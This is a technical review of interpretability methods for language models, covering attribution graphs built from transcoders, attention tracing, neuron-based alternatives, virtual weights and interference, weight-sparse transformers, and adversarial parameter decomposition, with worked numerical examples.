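| 0.625a + 0.625b | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual network | 0.2 | 1 |

The constants 0.2 and 0.6 act as error terms. Any weights would give the right output if the constant were chosen to fit. But no such formula correctly predicts the effects of removing a alone, b alone and both together, because the drops it predicts for removing a and b separately always add up to the drop it predicts for removing both. A real local replacement model is less rigid because its features have thresholds, but it also holds its error terms fixed when the features change.

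A transcoder could reproduce every activation exactly and still compute them differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether the replacement uses the same internal steps as the original. Cross-layer transcoders are at particular risk of being unfaithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces these to features in layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. This graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains such a chain, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

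The graph's edges describe a substitute network exactly, but researchers have to test whether they hold in the original network by intervening on it.

### How well graphs predict interventions

In the largest test of individual features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the features downstream changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence score and the size of the actual effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence score and no effect, or the reverse. Because influence scores have no sign, the test doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts which features raise others and which lower them.

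Part of this agreement is built in. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B and attention stays frozen, suppressing A almost has to change B as the edge predicts, because the edge and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues write that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative predictions are about indirect effects, for example that suppressing A changes B, which changes a later feature C and then the output.

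They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change to it and to the original model, then comparing the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Nearly all of that error comes from the difference in direction, because with a cosine of 0.8, even a perfectly scaled prediction leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained.

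The errors compound over further layers, so long chains of features need more testing than short ones. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, while the predicted size can become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

The experiments in the case studies are less demanding than these tests, in four ways.

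- They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect.
- They reversed activations instead of setting them to zero, because ablation often changed the output too little. One group in the acronym example had a clear effect only at −5 times its normal activation.
- They held attention patterns at their original values, so they could not reveal effects that work through attention.
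- They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

The last choice follows partly from the method, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers and adding its change at each one could count the same effect twice. The experimenters therefore fix the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and let only later layers respond. But picking the best range for each group of features makes the effects look larger than a range fixed in advance would. The case studies give good evidence that a group of features pushes the output in the stated direction, but weak evidence about the strength of any single edge.

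### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this output to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show how the model found that token, which is what needs explaining. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the text of option B but doesn't show how the model selected it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless", and chose case studies where attention was not central.

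The graph also includes only active features, although the model's answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that become active on questions about unknown people, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not normally show the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without the comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

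Error terms send edges to other nodes but receive none, so researchers cannot trace causes further back where error terms dominate. In one example, the prompt was a request for malware with the spelling scrambled. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is often what researchers most want to explain.

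### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another is

score = qᵀ W k

where q and k are the residual streams at the attending position (the query) and the position it might attend to (the key), and W is a matrix from the head's weights. If q is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and k is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score is the sum of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) over all pairs, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

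Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carry each edge. Features several layers apart are connected by too many routes to list. With five layers in between and 10 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or skip the layer at each step, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that the steps through MLP blocks, which were linear with transcoders, become nonlinear, so those edges may be accurate only very close to the original activations.

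For the Aunt Sally prompt, the extended graph shows two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads bring in information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads probably compensate when their attention is free to change.

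In the multiple-choice example, attention heads attend to the correct option because "correct answer" features are active on its text. Weakening these features on that option and adding them to another changed the model's answer. But error terms hid most of the process that had activated the features.

Haiku's judgement of whether a banana is yellow or red also depended on attention. The model answered "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red because different attention heads carried information from the features on "banana". The features themselves did not clearly explain the difference. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did when it did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

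These attributions explain a head's scores but not its final attention weights, because each weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.88 if the only other position scores 1, but 0.12 if that position scores 5. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of the other scores are important for explaining a weight.

Other researchers have changed the units or the model to make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to small subspaces of the queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made by replacing attention as well as the MLP blocks in Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*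 (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the total attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions, but the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

### Replications on open models

Several groups have reimplemented the method for open-weight models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In many cases, error terms still blocked the important paths.

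The replications also support using cross-layer transcoders. A common measure of a graph is its replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than those built with per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher.

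A replacement model can match the original model's outputs more closely without producing a more complete graph. In one experiment, researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for models that generate an image by removing noise in steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, "not a whole image".

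In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away over the past year from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

### Features or neurons?

A graph made of neurons would avoid some of these problems because neurons are parts of the original model. It would need no substitute for the MLP blocks and would have no reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that such graphs could be useful, but on their 18-layer model, neurons did worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure they used. Several studies published in late 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

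*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on which activations the audit ignores as too weak and what it counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the answer "John" (John the Ripper and the Gospel of John). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed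 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The case for neurons also depends on how many a graph would need. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one that activates the neuron or random text. This test is fairly easy, since random text is unlikely to resemble what the neuron responds to.

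But a small share of a large model's neurons can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The transcoder for Haiku averages 235 active features per token, but the comparison is unfair because that transcoder misses a substantial part of the MLP outputs and was not held to the same limit on loss.

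These counts are the numbers of neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions on text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. On the Llama tasks in the MIB benchmark, RelP's neuron circuits were among the most faithful found by any method. The 2026 results make neurons a serious alternative to features, particularly when researchers want to avoid error terms. The edges of a neuron graph still describe the model only approximately, because a neuron's response is nonlinear and tracing influence through it requires an approximation such as RelP.

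## Can influence be read from the weights, for all inputs at once?

Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for every prompt, but its edges depend partly on the strengths of direct connections between transcoder features, which are the same on every input. They are fixed because the vectors that a feature reads and writes are weights. If these strengths were enough to explain how features influence each other, one graph could cover the whole model.

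### The virtual weight

Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this does not establish whether the Polish feature always has this effect, or whether a feature for English surnames would have it on another prompt. Gradients through an ordinary MLP block cannot answer these questions either, because the gradient, like the activation, changes with the input.

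Transcoders separate the two. If a source feature s has activation aₛ and writes along the vector dₛ, it adds aₛdₛ to the residual stream. A later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with the vector that it reads, eₜ. Since the stream is a sum, the source's direct contribution to the target's input is

eₜ · (aₛdₛ) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation aₛ depends on the prompt. The product dₛ · eₜ is the virtual weight, which depends only on the weights. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues add up everything it writes before the target reads the stream:

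V(s→t) = (Σ dₛ(l)) · eₜ, over the layers l from the source's up to the one before the target's

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, a source in layer 2 and a target in layer 4. The source writes (1, 0, 2) to layer 2 and (1, 1, −1) to layer 3, which add up to (2, 1, 1). If the target reads (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the virtual weight is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The source contributes 1.8 on a prompt where its activation is 2, and 0.45 where it is 0.5. In a model that rescales the stream before each block, the contribution is also divided by a number that changes with the prompt but is the same for every source.

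Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call this property "edge invariance". If a feature's main contributor is active again on another input, they largely expect the feature to be active too, unless other features now oppose it. This exception is big because a contribution of 1.8 activates the target only if the total input exceeds its threshold, and the total depends on every other active feature.

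The same calculation works with a token's embedding in place of dₛ. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens most strongly connected to one early feature in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

To see how much such connections reveal, they tried to work out what features respond to without looking at any text that activates those features. They could use activations on hidden prompts as well as weights. For one feature in layer 8, the connections led back to semicolons at the current token, and to surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier ones. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and confirmed this when they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the hidden text. This is a fair test of the description, but it involved no intervention.

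They did intervene in the greater-than task, by zeroing all but the top k transcoder features in one late MLP block. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more of the block's own neurons to do the same. This tested which features matter, but not the virtual weights between them.

### Interference

A model seems to represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose five features share a plane, with their directions spaced 72° apart, and each should pass its value only to a matching feature in the next layer. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two non-neighbouring ones is cos 144° = −0.81. Each feature therefore has a nonzero virtual weight to all five features in the next layer, although only the connection to its matching feature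 is needed.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the other connections interference weights, and show them in small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight between them, because this doesn't hurt the model's performance. They also give an example from a real language model in which useful and useless weights overlap in size, so the interference can't be filtered out just by removing small weights.

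Ameisen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their 18-layer model. One feature promotes names of games, but many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They then checked, for a sample of 1,000 features, which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share belonged to pairs that were never active together. They call this result suggestive because some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text.

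Removing individual weights gives firmer evidence. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

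The largest weights are misleading for some features but not for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were very helpful to the model. But the largest weights of a feature that responds to the ends of French words linked it to Arabic script.

### Correcting for co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove interference by scaling each virtual weight by how strongly the two features fire together. They used two versions:

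ERA = E[aₛ × 1(aₜ > 0)] × V

TWERA = (E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]) × V

E[…] is the average over a dataset's tokens, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average direct contribution, counting only tokens where the target is active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

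Suppose that a dataset has ten tokens and that the target is active on two of them, with activations of 1 and 3.

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activations on those two tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 and 2 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| B | 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 20 and 20 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both corrections eliminate B, which has the largest virtual weight but is never active with the target. They also rank C first, although it has the smallest virtual weight. In practice, TWERA made the connections of the games feature much easier to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues also found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values. The correction therefore removes interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important.

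The correction also makes the result depend on the data again. On a different text, B might have an activation of 1 on the token where the target's is 3. Its TWERA would then be 2.25, the highest of the three, although no weight has changed. A corrected weight describes an average over a dataset, as the average effect of an ablation does. A connection that ordinary text never uses can still matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference, but say that this needs serious scrutiny.

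A more accurate measure of importance would not by itself make the weights readable. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens of training text to estimate how much each virtual weight changes the output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. But almost half of the virtual weights in a random sample helped the model on average. They estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that removing interference is not enough, and that a sparse description probably requires better units than these tokens and features.

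### Suppression and attention

Both corrections miss connections that work by keeping a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose one such connection has a virtual weight of −5 and keeps its target inactive whenever its source is active. The two features are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both 0, as they are for interference. Yet without the connection, the model might decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan.

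Suppression also mattered in the one-layer model. One of its features fires on line breaks in lists of code declarations. The feature's largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The large weights therefore don't show that the feature tracks position. Turner and colleagues found that the most helpful direct connections included strongly negative ones from white space other than line breaks. The connection from line breaks is weakly positive. Both kinds of token contribute similar amounts of input through attention, but the negative connections counteract it for the other white space, so the feature fires strongly only on line breaks.

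The virtual weight also leaves out influence that travels through attention heads. The strength of such a connection is a fixed number times an attention weight that changes with the prompt. Researchers could compute the fixed number for every head, but they would still need to know which positions each head attends to, and when. Ameisen and colleagues add that the calculation would miss influence that passes through several heads in turn.

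Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing attention at its values on one prompt. They use transcoders for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, so with attention fixed, every direct connection between features is exactly linear. To find a circuit, they trace the output's gradient backwards and drop each weak node as soon as they reach it, so that influence passing through it doesn't count towards any other node's attribution. The activation at the end of the circuit equals the sum of the attributions of its starting nodes, so they can score the circuit without running the model again.

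Ge and colleagues consider it an advantage that this involves no intervention, because ablations can trigger backups. The sum is exact for the substitute graph, but the original network may work differently. On IOI, their circuits used the same heads as the circuit Wang and colleagues found, but the features differed between the two orders of the names. This difference fits the two groups of prompts that Franco and colleagues found, although the evidence is a close reading of one example of each order. The "global" circuits in the paper's title run from input to output, while the "local" ones explain a feature inside the network. Both can describe a single prompt, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis might not generalise to other settings.

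### All 10,000 sums

Virtual weights worked best on a domain small enough to test completely. Ameisen and colleagues returned to the 10,000 sums they had used to label Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them, without correcting for co-activation.

Most of the connections in this smaller map make sense, and they extend the structure of the attribution graph for 36 + 59 to other sums. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the "lookup table" features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

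Restricting the features removes most of the interference, because it leaves out the millions of features unrelated to addition. But the choice of prompts determines which features stay, so the map covers only a region of inputs. It also describes the replacement model rather than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues support the map with interventions on 36 + 59, which test the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer on that one sum.

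They found a few readable cases outside addition. For example, the inputs to Haiku's "harmful request" features include features for many specific kinds of harm. But they found most global connections "rather difficult to understand". Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts.

### Describing features from their weights

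A less ambitious use of the weights is to describe one feature at a time. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called WeightLens.

1. Find the tokens whose embeddings have unusually strong connections to the feature, and the output tokens that the feature promotes unusually strongly.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to it, and add the tokens that describe them to the list of candidates.
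3. Run the model on each candidate input token alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because the weights are often misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but its strongest direct connections are to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A better clue is its very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 that also responds to "all". The check can also reject good candidates. For example, a feature for plotting code has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots", but these words do not activate the plotting feature outside code.

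WeightLens produced a description that passed the check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those from methods that look at the texts on which a feature is most active. But they more often missed some of what activates the feature, because many features also respond to particular contexts.

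For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens, which does depend on the inputs. It takes 100 texts that activate a feature and uses attributions to find which earlier tokens and features activated it in each text. It then groups the texts by these causes, and a language model describes each group. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, features had 4.5 such groups on average, so a list of a feature's strongest weights would mix several triggers.

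Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. They scaled or removed each feature's activation and asked a language model whether the described concept became more or less common in the output. Both methods scored low, and so did the existing methods they were compared with. The researchers suggest that other features compensate when only one is changed, and that changing groups of features would be a better test. So far, the evidence supports the descriptions of what activates a feature much better than any claim about its effect on the output.

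### Training models to have readable weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model's own weights can serve as the map, without transcoders or reconstruction errors.

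They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was necessary as well as sufficient.

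The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The circuit uses about a fifth of the 41 connections its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without data from the task. But a circuit for nested lists has components with hundreds of other connections, and they expect it would be hard to trace from the weights alone.

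Researchers used the nested-list circuit to predict failures on new kinds of input. To decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. These results are stronger evidence of generality than ablations on the original prompts, because the prediction came before the test and concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

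Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, so those circuits may not be typical. They also consider replacing activations with averages an imperfect test of faithfulness. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

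Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace the most capable models. They instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed a channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They picked both channels by hand, so the experiments show that some individual variables carry over to an ordinary model, but not that the ordinary model's weights connect those variables in the same way.

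## Can explanations of single prompts be combined into one of the whole model?

A model's virtual weights are mostly too tangled to interpret, so some researchers hope to explain the whole model by combining explanations of many single inputs. Parameter decomposition, which is designed for this, splits a model's weight matrices into pieces that add up to the original weights and identifies which pieces the model needs on each input. Unlike a transcoder's features, these pieces are weights that the original architecture can run in any combination. But a decomposition can reproduce the model's output on every known input without explaining how the model works.

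### A decomposition that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. For every input in a dataset, we make up a set of weights that gives the model's output on that input when it replaces all the model's weights. We mark each of these pieces as needed only on its own input. One last piece, never marked as needed, makes the pieces add up to the real weights. Each input now has a perfect explanation that uses a single piece. But we could make up the pieces for the inputs without looking inside the model, so they are just a lookup table of its outputs and won't work on new inputs.

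Suppose a network computes y = 3x₁ + 5x₂, so its weights are (3, 5), and the dataset has only two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A sensible decomposition has the pieces A = (3, 0), needed on the first input, and B = (0, 5), needed on the second. A made-up one has C = (3, 4) for the first input and D = (−2, 5) for the second, where the 4 and the −2 are arbitrary, plus a remainder of (2, −4).

| Weights in use | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
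|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3 | 5 |
| Only the needed piece, A or B | 3 | 5 |
| A and B together | 3 | 5 |
| Only the needed piece, C or D | 3 | 5 |
| C and D together | 1 | 9 |

Both decompositions are perfect when we run only the needed piece, but the made-up one fails when we also run a piece that is supposed to be irrelevant.

### The condition for joining explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues rule out lookup tables by requiring that, on any input, one can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To state this precisely, they give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, and multiply the piece by a mask

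m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with an importance of 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1. The output must stay approximately the same for every choice of r for every piece.

An ordinary faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once, which is only one of these choices. It can miss two pieces that cancel each other out. Under the stricter condition, both count as needed because removing either one alone changes the output.

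The condition is what allows explanations to be joined. Let S₁ be the pieces needed on input x₁, and S₂ those needed on x₂. Now run the model on x₁ with the pieces in either set. Everything in S₁ is on, as it must be. The other pieces in S₂ are unneeded on x₁, so leaving them on is one of the permitted choices, and the output stays the same. The argument for x₂ is identical, so

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

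where f(x | S) is the output on x with only the pieces in S. One can add a third input in the same way, then a fourth. The joined set also covers any new input whose needed pieces all belong to it, so the result is a claim about a region of inputs, provided the condition holds there too.

This guarantee doesn't limit the length of the combined explanation. If each new input requires many new pieces, the combined set soon contains the whole original model. Combining explanations is therefore useful only if they overlap a lot.

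### How VPD finds the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the pieces to meet this condition. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices and a small remainder: W = Σ u vᵀ + Δ. Each rank-one matrix is a parameter subcomponent, which reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.
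2. Run the model on some text and pass its activations to the importance function, a second network that estimates g for every subcomponent at every token.
3. Draw random values of r, run the model with the resulting masks, and measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original output probabilities and the new ones.
4. Repeat this with adversarial values of r. An optimiser, called the adversary, searches for these by changing r in whatever direction increases the divergence.
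5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce both divergences, the total importance and the size of the remainder. Then return to step 2 with new text.

The training also penalises subcomponents that the model needs often, because a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If the model fully needs a subcomponent at n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This formula gives 4,484 for one subcomponent needed at 500 tokens and a total of 3,986 for two needed at 250 tokens each, so splitting a subcomponent lowers the penalty when its two mechanisms are active at different times.

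Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they made available, the model uses about 10,000 overall and an average of about 205 at each token. The importance function's dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model itself has.

VPD has two predecessors. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used components that were each as large as the whole model, which takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls APD impractical because of the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to training settings. The stochastic version (SPD) introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the importance function and the random ablations. VPD's main additions are the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.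 The adversary was needed because random ablations mostly test average cases. In decompositions trained without it, a search could find permitted ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

### Does VPD avoid the lookup table?

A method that was becoming more like a lookup table would use more pieces whenever more were available. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each time, it used 6,500 to 7,000, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. By contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. In one comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one. For subcomponents in the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

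They also tested whether the pieces still work when the rest of the model changes. They trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output, either with every MLP block replaced in sequence or with each transcoder receiving the original model's activations. The transcoders did well in the setting they were trained for but increased the model's loss 3 to 20 times as much in the other, because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD increased the loss by about the same amount in both settings (0.32 to 0.42), although the best transcoders increased it less in the setting they were trained for.

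This is good evidence that VPD does not memorise inputs one by one, but it does not show that the needed pieces are complete. Running only those pieces raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the importances are turned into masks. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model needs hundreds of subcomponents for all its predictions on this sentence, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for those needed to predict "her". They kept the subcomponents fixed and lowered their importances as far as possible while keeping "her" likely. They ran this search once with an adversary and once without.

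Without the adversary, only six subcomponents remained, forming two readable pathways. Four carry the information that "princess" is female through the first MLP block and the last attention layer to the word "lost". The other two, in a later MLP block, respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With the adversary, 150 remained, including nearly all of these six. The table gives the probability of "her" under three kinds of ablation.

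| Ablation of the other subcomponents | Six kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| As much as their importances allow | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents pass the usual test for a circuit. They even predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. But they fail completely when the adversary controls the ablation of the other subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six promote "her" without suppressing the pathways that favour other words. If an ablation removes those pathways, the model readily predicts "her", but if it leaves them on and removes whatever suppresses them, the model predicts another word. A search with random ablations kept 14 subcomponents, but these also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

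They conclude that this problem probably affects most methods that find circuits by masking without an adversary. How serious it is depends on the claim being made. The six subcomponents are sufficient when the others are off, as the 0.895 shows, but they don't fully explain why the intact model predicts "her". An earlier search for the worst subsets of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small found a similar gap between sufficiency and completeness.

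The graph of 150 is not complete either. The figure of 0.443 came from an adversary that took only four steps and controlled only the subcomponents active on this prompt, while the others varied at random. A stronger adversary would probably lower the figure. The search also rewarded any increase in the probability of "her", even above the model's own 0.586, so the graph can leave out subcomponents that lower that probability. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 probably play some role, but the search may have kept some only because the adversary could exploit their absence.

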